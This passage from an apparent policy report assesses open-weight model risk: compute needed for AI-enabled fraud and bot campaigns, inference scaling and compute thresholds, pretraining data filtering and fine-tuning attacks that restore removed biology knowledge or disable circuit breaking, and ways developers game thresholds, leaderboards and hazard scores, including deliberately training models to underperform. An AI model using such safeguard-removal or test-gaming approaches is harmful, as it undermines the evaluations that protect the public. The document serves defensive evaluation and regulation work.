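- **Email fraud**, based on a 2015 case in which the network company Ubiquiti lost more than $46 million. A model writes about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks.
- **Political bots**, based on a network of 13,000 accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum.
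- **Fake nude images**, based on the DeepNude app. A model makes about 100,000 images over a month or more.
- **Voice cloning**, in which models transcribe what a victim says, write a reply and speak it in a copied voice within a second or two.

Puri measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each step took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Puri then ran simulations with different model sizes, numbers of messages and amounts of available time, and widened the resulting range tenfold in each direction to allow for omitted steps and more efficient methods.

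A single V100, or a single Apple M2 Ultra desktop chip, could handle a large part of the estimated range for each of the four campaigns. Neither chip was under US export controls. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would exceed even the highest estimates. The political bots needed at most 10 million tokens of output, which would cost $10 at $1 per million.

These results concern computing power, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved models of this size are good enough for every campaign. The email simulation assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, and getting it may be the hardest part. The political campaign is probably the most realistic, because other research that Puri cites found open models with as few as 7 billion parameters about as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

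Puri also concludes that a regulator could not set a compute limit low enough to stop such campaigns, because many ordinary uses of AI need as much compute or more. The table compares these uses with the two text campaigns. The campaigns' compute ranges come from multiplying Puri's figures for messages, tokens and model size, assuming two operations per parameter.

| Use | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
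| Email fraud campaign | 10¹⁵ to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Political bot campaign | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Transcribing a 20-person call centre for a day | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for a day | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends adverts | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

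The figures don't support Puri's claim that every ordinary workload needs more compute than every campaign. The call centre needs less than either text campaign, and only the advertising system clearly needs more than both. Puri also miscalculates the tokens for email screening. The stated inputs multiply to 10 million, not 800,000, and correcting this raises the compute estimate to about 10¹⁶ FLOP.

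Puri's conclusion requires only the weaker claim that harmful and ordinary uses overlap in the compute they need. A limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP would stop most versions of the two text campaigns, but it would also stop the protein research and the advertising system and probably interfere with automated driving. Raising the limit to 10¹⁸ FLOP would allow most of the ordinary uses, but also both campaigns.

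### How soon strong models run at home

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best open or closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared models on GPQA Diamond, a broader knowledge test, an index of several benchmarks and a leaderboard based on users' preferences.

OpenAI's closed model o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025 the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter open model that scored 74%. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 16 gigabytes, half the memory of an RTX 5090 graphics card. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 62% in August 2025, the same as the closed o1-mini eleven months earlier.

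Small open models are more likely than others to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, so Epoch AI thinks the real lag may be somewhat longer than it estimated. The estimate is also more than a year old, and Epoch AI had listed no newer edition by late November 2026.

If that estimate still holds, an ability that first appears in a closed model reaches well-equipped users of open weights about four months later, the lag Epoch AI measured in early 2026, and owners of gaming cards within a year. However, the two lags come from different years and different measures, and neither covers dangerous abilities. Small models may take longer to gain knowledge of obscure pathogens than general reasoning, because factual knowledge depends heavily on parameter count.

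A developer who publishes a model too large for home use should expect the hardware barrier to last months rather than years. Releasing small distilled versions at the same time can shorten it further.

### The dispute over falling prices

Researchers disagree about how fast tasks are getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the price fell almost half as fast. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

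Zhu's November 2026 revision gives a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu found no clear evidence that the price per completed task fell.

These rates imply very different futures for a task that costs $10,000 today.

| Yearly change | Based on | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
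| None | Zhu, per task (no fall established) | $10,000 |
| 40% fall | Zhu, per token | $3,600 |
| 5-fold fall | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | $400 |
| 10-fold fall | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | $100 |
| 13-fold fall | Epoch AI | About $60 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Zhu tracked overall list prices across the market, including many models that no cost-conscious buyer would choose, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best value. When Zhu looked only at the cheapest models above a capability threshold, their price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold, which is still far slower than a fivefold fall.

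Zhu found no fall in the price of completed tasks, but this result is too weak to settle the dispute or to show that prices stayed the same. Zhu applied token counts from July or August 2026 to all the earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the research behind the 13-fold estimate, and Zhu says the data can't test that estimate.

For release decisions, the cheapest capable model matters more than the market average, because an attacker would choose the cheapest one. This favours the approach of Gundlach and colleagues, but their data end in November 2025. Zhu found no overall fall in price per token between January and July 2026, so the earlier pace of decline may not have continued.

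In Zhu's results, the list price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year, and nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more ability for a similar price. The running cost on release day therefore reasonably predicts what that model will cost next year, but it is a poor guide to how soon newer models will match its abilities for less.

Prices may also fall fastest for the most advanced abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. They also found that open models were most of the best-value options at low and middle prices, so someone looking for moderate ability at the lowest cost would often choose open weights.

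### Counting inference in regulation

More inference can also make a model more capable, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this undermines legal thresholds on training compute. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is above both the EU and American thresholds, although the model's actual training compute is below them.

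The rule has limits because many methods stop improving results after a certain amount of inference, and getting past that point takes substantial research. Ord thought in early 2025 that developers were overcoming this quickly, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference helps most when a user can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, so it probably helps more with hacking than with biology.

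Ord also thinks that heavy inference makes open weights less useful and less dangerous, since each user has to pay for it. This is true of everyday use, but open weights could remain dangerous in the hands of a well-funded attacker, such as a state or a rich criminal group, who needs extra inference for only a few important tasks. Ord describes someone spending 100,000 times the normal amount on a small number of tasks.

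No major compute threshold covers inference by users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice in September 2026, and found nothing about inference in their thresholds. The thresholds in the newer California and New York laws don't cover it either. The EU does count some inference by developers, such as generating private training data, but not inference by users.

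Adding users' inference to the thresholds would be difficult because training compute is a fixed property of a model, while inference depends on who is using it and for what. Ord points out that existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and that including inference would mean regulating dangerous uses. He suggests covering models above 10²⁶ FLOP and those above perhaps 10²⁴ whose later training lets them benefit from long inference. This would cover DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which the company built on V3, and many other open reasoning models. Ord concedes that this compromise would make the rules more complicated and less clear.

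Cloud companies could do some of the monitoring. Ansari describes proposals to make them check customers' identities and keep records, as banks do to prevent money laundering. These checks are harder for inference than for training, because few customers train large models, while inference involves enormous numbers of small requests, and reading them would invade users' privacy. Ansari reviewed 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, and some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But his ratings apply to big commercial providers, and he treats open models on people's own machines as a gap in coverage.

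Developers of open models can address part of this problem by testing hazardous tasks at several inference budgets before release. For each task, they could report the success rate with $10, $1,000 and $100,000 of inference. Many more people could afford to misuse a model that fails at $10 but succeeds at $1,000 than one that needs $100,000, and a regulator could see this difference without monitoring anyone's use.

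## Training data as evidence of what a model does not know

Attackers can remove a model's refusals or reverse unlearning with little effort because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Pretraining filtering removes hazardous material from the data before the developer first trains the model. This is supposed to leave no such knowledge to recover, so attackers should need much more effort to raise the model's dangerous capabilities.

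A record of the training data could count as evidence in favour of releasing a model. Tse and colleagues describe filtering training data as one of the most durable defences for open weights, since nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. But the evidence is indirect, because the record shows which documents the developer removed, and a reviewer has to infer from that what the model can't do. The inference fails if the filter missed too much or if the model gained the ability some other way.

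### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of a training-data filter. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to train models that lacked the biological knowledge most useful for making weapons.

The filtering began with examples of what to remove, which were 24,453 scientific papers on risky biology that specialists had already collected, and examples of what to keep, which were 66,360 papers on general biology.

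The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from the risky papers, then discarded those that were also common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them, so they passed without further checks.

A small language model, trained as a classifier on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, estimated the probability that each remaining document was hazardous. The researchers set the threshold for removal at about 1%, so the classifier removed even slightly suspicious documents.

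The researchers replaced the removed text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a filtered model might have done worse only because it had trained on less data.

The word list flagged about 98% of the hazardous documents in a held-out, labelled test set. It also flagged many harmless ones, which made up more than half of everything it flagged when the test included ordinary web pages. The classifier is meant to recover some of these harmless documents.

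A filter that misses 2% of hazardous documents would still let 2,000 through if a dataset contained 100,000. The true miss rate could also be higher, because about nine in ten of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and all the training text was in English.

Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training, so the compute required is a poor reason to skip it. The amount of data removed depends heavily on the filter settings. The word list alone removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, while the word list followed by a lenient classifier, with a threshold of 50%, removed 0.9%. A developer's truthful claim to have filtered its data therefore doesn't show how much it removed.

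### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using about a hundredth of the compute of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The "strong" filter used only the word list throughout training. The "weak" filter added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which included extra scientific and instructional text.

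The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Dombrowski and colleagues also used. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on these questions, so the researchers dropped 405 of the 1,273 that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, they hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

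| Model | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the strong filter reduced the model to guessing. With the options shown, the two filters removed only about 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from test-taking tricks, which the researchers could not fully exclude. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's average was higher mostly because of one reading test, so the increase probably isn't a benefit of filtering.

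The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 risky papers, some of which were the sources for the test questions. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It did not raise the filtered models' scores on the hazard test.

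The attack, however, took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost less than $150 even at twice the hourly price DeepSeek assumed. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because the proxy's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

The filtered models could still use risky information they had never learned if it was supplied with the question. They did well on 1,000 questions written from the summaries of risky papers when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

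How much this failure matters depends on whether the information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find it, a person can too, so the model adds little. However, a model can read and combine many papers faster than a novice can. Casper and colleagues note that experts search their own field better than other people do, which suggests that a model that lacks knowledge of a field might also search it badly. They know of no test of this in large models.

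The study has other limits. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, worked only with text and were not trained as assistants. The hazard test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. A cleverer attack might also have succeeded.

### Weaker results at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers' own experiments have shown smaller effects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove hazardous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on questions about these hazards from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's lead over random guessing. Scores on science,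 programming and other general tests did not fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled data, so they compared classifiers on documents written by a language model. A classifier that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.96 out of 1. But when they added it as a second stage after a smaller classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazard questions than the unfiltered model. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A high test score is therefore weak evidence that a filter works unless the test documents came from the real training data. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the filtered knowledge.

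OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss with the weapons filters it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction, after training both to stop refusing. gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

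This is the closest thing to a test of filtering on a large model, but it is a poor one because the two models may have differed in other ways, and halving the text on a subject still leaves a lot to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the hazardous text and accepted the loss of many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is probably sensitive to such details, and add that developers often publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison. Given the gpt-oss result, a reviewer can infer little about a model's ability from a developer's statement that it filtered the data.

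### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document. Short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from the few French phrases scattered through the English pages it was trained on.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens from training data. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have truly dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one method, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In another, the researchers also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

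The study trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest model trained with placeholders did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents reduced the equivalent compute only about thirtyfold. The 7,000-fold figure is less certain because it seems to depend on extending a trend beyond the models trained. The largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, if the amount of text grew in step with model size.

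The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They matched the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the unfiltered model's level. The model with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as a model that had unlearned medicine after training, and the one with filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. They filtered more aggressively, and the studies used different measures and subjects, which may explain much of the gap. In both studies, filtering made the ability harder to train into the model, but not impossible.

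The method depends on accurate labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when the researchers added more errors, the filter became much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter threshold, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

Filtering worked better as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Among the models in these experiments with a stated size and an unfiltered counterpart, the largest had 6.9 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many.

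### Where the inference breaks down

**Cyber attack.** Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than dangerous biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming, whereas much of dangerous biology is in specialist papers that most users never need. Finding a memory error to fix it takes most of the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive and defensive security as an open problem for filtering, and none of the experiments above tested it. Removing enough text to weaken a model's hacking would probably also weaken the programming skills that make it useful. Filtering would also not affect general skills such as planning, and weaknesses in these caused most of gpt-oss's failures on hacking puzzles.

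A training data record is evidence of what a model does not know only in the field that the data filter covered. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, for example, was trained to keep papers on offensive cybersecurity because it was meant to remove only risky biology.

Filtering toxic text out of training data doesn't reliably make a model resist being made toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. According to Casper and colleagues, the effects of filtering also seem less durable for some narrow scientific topics than for whole fields.

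A capable model may use the remaining harmless text to infer what the developer removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models combined scattered pieces of information into general knowledge that no single document contained. It isn't clear how often this happens with dangerous skills, or how much harmless text it takes. Researchers can't yet predict which training documents produce which abilities. Developers want to remove the text that teaches a skill, but filters remove text about a subject, and the two only partly overlap.

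**Distillation and synthetic data.** Even if a developer filters the pretraining data carefully, later training on answers from an unfiltered teacher model may restore the missing knowledge. There is little direct evidence of how much knowledge this restores. In the nearest example, OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss, researchers had another model, o3, insert errors into laboratory procedures and then trained gpt-oss to find them. The trained model still did worse than human experts at this task, so the synthetic data did not supply the whole skill. An attacker could also use a strong unfiltered model to write training text, which would make data less of an obstacle than O'Brien and colleagues expect.

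Distillation can also help a developer keep a subject out of a model. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment that trained a new model on the outputs of a teacher model that had unlearned a subject, and the new model matched one trained only on harmless data. A reviewer therefore needs to know what knowledge the teacher had, as well as what was in the original dataset.

### What a reviewer should ask for

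A reviewer can't determine what was in the training data from the published weights, so this indicator is hard to measure without the developer's help. Three kinds of evidence would make a claim about the data credible.

A description of a training-data filter should name the harm it targeted, the method, the threshold, the languages covered and the share of text removed. It should cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, synthetic data and any teacher models, because a filter applied only to pretraining misses the stages where developers add the most specialised text.

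Independent specialists should read some of the documents that the filter kept, to estimate how many hazardous ones it missed. A purely random sample isn't enough. If an auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds nothing hazardous, up to 0.1% of the documents could still be hazardous, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the sample size. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter kept about 375 million pretraining documents, so 0.1% would be 375,000, about 15 times as many as they used in their attack. It would be more efficient to check documents that the filter nearly removed, and to plant known hazardous ones in the training data before filtering to see how many it catches.

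O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the text they had removed from the training data, which an attacker could use as a ready-made training set. Auditors would need confidential access to see it.

To test whether a model can relearn what the filter removed, evaluators should fine-tune it on that kind of material at several budgets and report the hazard score at each. They should also test it with relevant documents and a search tool, and then with fine-tuning and documents together, since no defence in *Deep Ignorance* withstood that combination. The results are much easier to interpret alongside those of an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Training a second copy of a very large model would cost too much, but a developer could train two small models, one with the same filter and one without. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all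 the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*.

The relearning tests should carry the most weight. If the modified model scores high on them, its clean training data record doesn't matter. A clean record helps when the model scores low, because it makes weak elicitation a less likely explanation for the result.

Current disclosures fall far short of this. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. For gpt-oss, OpenAI named the source of the filter and the rough reduction in biology text, but gave no miss rate. Casper and colleagues describe early cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove it had followed a stated training process without revealing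 the data, but such a proof would not show that the filter caught what it should have. A reviewer who has only a sentence about filtering should assume that the model knows what an unfiltered one would.

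## How developers can game the indicators

A developer can easily claim to have filtered its training data, and the claim may reveal nothing about the model. The other indicators usually take more work to manipulate, but developers can change all of them without changing the hazard. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Training compute and capability rose together for years when no law was based on either. Once a law imposes duties based on compute, developers have a reason to look for ways to increase capability without using more compute.

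### Gaming, legitimate responses and lobbying

Suppose a law requires safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer has planned a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵. Training a weaker model with less compute is a legitimate response, because the hazard falls too. The developer games the threshold if it instead reaches the planned ability with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by training on another model's answers. It could also lobby legislators to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. Lobbying would change only the rule, and opponents can argue against the change, as they can in the dispute over the EU's threshold.

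A reviewer rarely needs to prove that a developer intended to game an indicator, because a model distilled to save money is as dangerous as one distilled to escape a rule. Intent matters more to a regulator who wants to fine the developer.

### Precedents from other industries

Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars. The targets changed in steps, so a carmaker could get an easier one by making a car just heavy enough to reach the next step. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that vehicle weights rose in response. In an earlier draft, they reported that 10% of Japanese vehicles bunched at the steps. They also estimated that the extra danger heavier cars pose to other road users caused a loss of about $1,500 for each altered car sold. A size threshold for AI could have a similar side effect if it encouraged developers to put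 dangerous abilities into small models, which many more people can run.

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and some firms stay just below that number. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Their main estimate of the cost to the country was 3.4% of GDP. A fairly small burden on firms can therefore change what they do. Because the rule is meant to spare small firms, a firm games it by splitting itself in two on paper, but not by really having only 49 employees.

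The closest precedent in computing is the US export controls on AI chips. Ansari notes that these controls define restricted chips by performance thresholds. The October 2022 rules used thresholds for how fast a chip calculates and how fast it transfers data to and from other chips. Nvidia kept the calculating speed of its A100 chip, cut the data transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, in a similar way. A year later, the US government removed the data transfer rate from the definition, which brought both chips under the controls. A year's delay would be worse for open-weight models, because those published before the rule was corrected can't be recalled.

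### Looking for models just below 10²⁵ FLOP

Economists detect this kind of behaviour by counting the cases just on the favourable side of a threshold and comparing that count with what a smooth distribution would predict. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes avoidance as a possibility, but cites no developer who has done it and gives no such count for the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

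The lack of a known case is weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding the threshold, because models clustered just below it would be hard to detect. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. Many developers don't publish their compute, and the two standard ways of estimating it differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, enough to move a model from 8 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, so the strongest incentive to stay below the threshold is recent. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a convincing example of avoidance, since its compute was only a third of the threshold and DeepSeek had good reasons to save money.

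### Size and training compute

Parameter count is the easiest indicator to game. If a rule doesn't say which parameters to count, the developer of a mixture-of-experts model can report only the active ones, which makes DeepSeek-V3 a 37-billion-parameter model instead of a 671-billion one. Anyone who reads the published architecture can correct this. Distillation takes more work and is harder to detect, because the parameter count doesn't show that a small model learned from a strong one. A reviewer would need to test the small model's capabilities to find out how strong it is.

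Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to get more ability out of the compute that a threshold counts.

| Method | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | None, but some laws may not count it | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Training on another model's outputs, or reusing it in related ways | Up to about 10-fold | Cover the new model if the old one was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
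| Adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train | 20% to 76% | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴, or cautiously to 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Using much more inference | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The EU and California both now count a developer's own fine-tuning toward a model's training compute, which mostly closes the fine-tuning loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos based their 15% figure on a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls slowly as compute rises. Under that law, a 2% fall in error, the smallest they consider reliably detectable, takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. But they also cite a training method that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, so a rule that ignored anything under 15% would miss it.

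Reusing other models matters more for small open-weight models, and the proposed rules would cover some that current thresholds miss. The 8-billion-parameter model described earlier has an official total of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the EU threshold, but its teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The first rule would cover the model because of its teacher, and the second because its total is above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer published the teacher's answers, the official total would fall to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and only the first rule would apply.

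The tenfold adjustment is less well supported. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on distilled models being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but a model a tenth the size doesn't necessarily need only a tenth of the compute to reach the same ability. In their own comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction, though one model they cite took a fiftieth of the compute.

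A rule that covers every model distilled from a large teacher doesn't need an exact figure, but the regulator has to know which model was the teacher. A developer may have collected answers from another company's model without permission, or may have trained a strong teacher that it never released. Pistillo and Villalobos call an unreleased teacher an "incognito" model, and say that catching it depends on whether regulators look at models that companies use only internally.

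Pistillo and Villalobos expect cost to discourage developers from relying on extra inference, which makes every use of the model more expensive. This is reasonable for hosted models, but users pay for inference on open-weight models, so the developer has less reason to avoid it.

Records outside the developer's control, such as cloud companies' billing data, could expose some undercounting. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise AI training from power and network use was 95% accurate in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their work. Its accuracy also falls when a developer splits training among several providers.

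### What happened on public leaderboards

Developers have gamed benchmarks mainly to make their models look better. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that some companies could test many versions of an unreleased model privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period.

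Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice and got 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between the two. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

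The size of the real effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

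LMArena's estimate is plausible for luck alone, because chance affects scores less as votes accumulate. Developers can also use private tests to learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues submitted two differently trained versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097 with overlapping margins of error. They also found that training on Arena conversations raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from similar questions, with little benefit on other tasks. This is evidence against LMArena's claim that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model. However, as LMArena points out, an AI judge scored that test, so human voters might have reacted differently.

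LMArena's September 2025 policy still allowed developers to test several versions of a model privately. LMArena now marks the scores as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release.

Contamination may have inflated some coding scores, which could explain why GLM-5.2 did worse on CAISI's unpublished programming test than Z.ai's own comparison suggested. But the public tests may have suited the model better, and a reviewer can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

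### Lowering a capability score

A developer who wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a hazard test, and can lower the reported score by running the test several times and reporting only the lowest result. If the test has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest of ten runs will be about 4.6 points below the true score on average. An allowance of two standard errors, or 6 points, would cover this gap, but not the average gap of nearly 7 points for the lowest of 50 runs.

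Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss two other methods. A developer can deliberately train a model to do badly on a test, which takes work and may damage useful abilities. It can also leave the model unchanged and test it with poor prompts or tools, which saves money. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage both, since customers may take a low benchmark score as a sign of a poor product. This argument is good when applied to tests of programming or general science, but much weaker for a test of virus production, because few customers want a high score and a low one makes the developer look responsible.

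The proposal to save money by testing in stages also gives developers a way to game the result. In the worked example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, against a threshold of 0.99. To fall below the threshold through GPQA Diamond alone, the benchmark with the most weight, it would have to score about 26 percentage points lower there. With staged testing, any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro skips the remaining tests, so a developer could avoid them by lowering that one score.

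Statistical checks can reveal some gaming because scores on related benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. A model that does well on three tests and very badly on the fourth deserves a closer look. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and rely partly on whistleblowers to report violations. They want the regulator's score to count if it is substantially higher than the developer's when the regulator uses the developer's stated method.

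Selective testing is hard to detect because outsiders may never learn of tests that a developer ran but didn't report. A developer can also make a model's marginal risk look small by choosing the strongest available model as the baseline. Asking developers to state their tests, number of runs and baseline before they see any results would make both tactics harder to use.

### Modification effort, running cost and data

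A developer can make its safeguards look strong by testing them only with weak attacks, as Hossain and colleagues demonstrated. Weak testing is cheaper, and a developer may do it without meaning to mislead, so reviewers should ask how many attacks and settings the developer tried.

A model's reported running cost depends on the hardware and prices the developer assumes. A 120-billion-parameter model needs three H100 chips to hold its weights at 16 bits per parameter, but only one at 4 bits. At $2 per chip-hour, the first set-up costs $6 an hour and the second $2. The developer can also quote the price of its own service, which it sets. Other hosts' prices would reveal an inflated figure, but only after the weights are released. Before then, an evaluator can price the cheapest set-up that still runs the model well.

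Weak elicitation can also make misuse look more expensive than it is. If a test set-up halves the model's success rate, it doubles the measured cost per completed task.

Claims about training data can be true and still misleading, for example if a developer filtered the pretraining text but then distilled from a teacher model trained on unfiltered data. Relearning tests are harder to game because they depend on the model's weights rather than on what the developer says about the data.

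### Remedies

Anti-avoidance definitions, such as those of Pistillo and Villalobos, are useful for known methods, but developers will find new ones, and each will need a new definition and an estimate of how much compute it saves. An early draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, regardless of how much compute they used themselves. This would have covered an efficient model trained by an unforeseen method, but it required a judgement about performance, which a simple compute count avoids. The final version of the bill dropped this provision.

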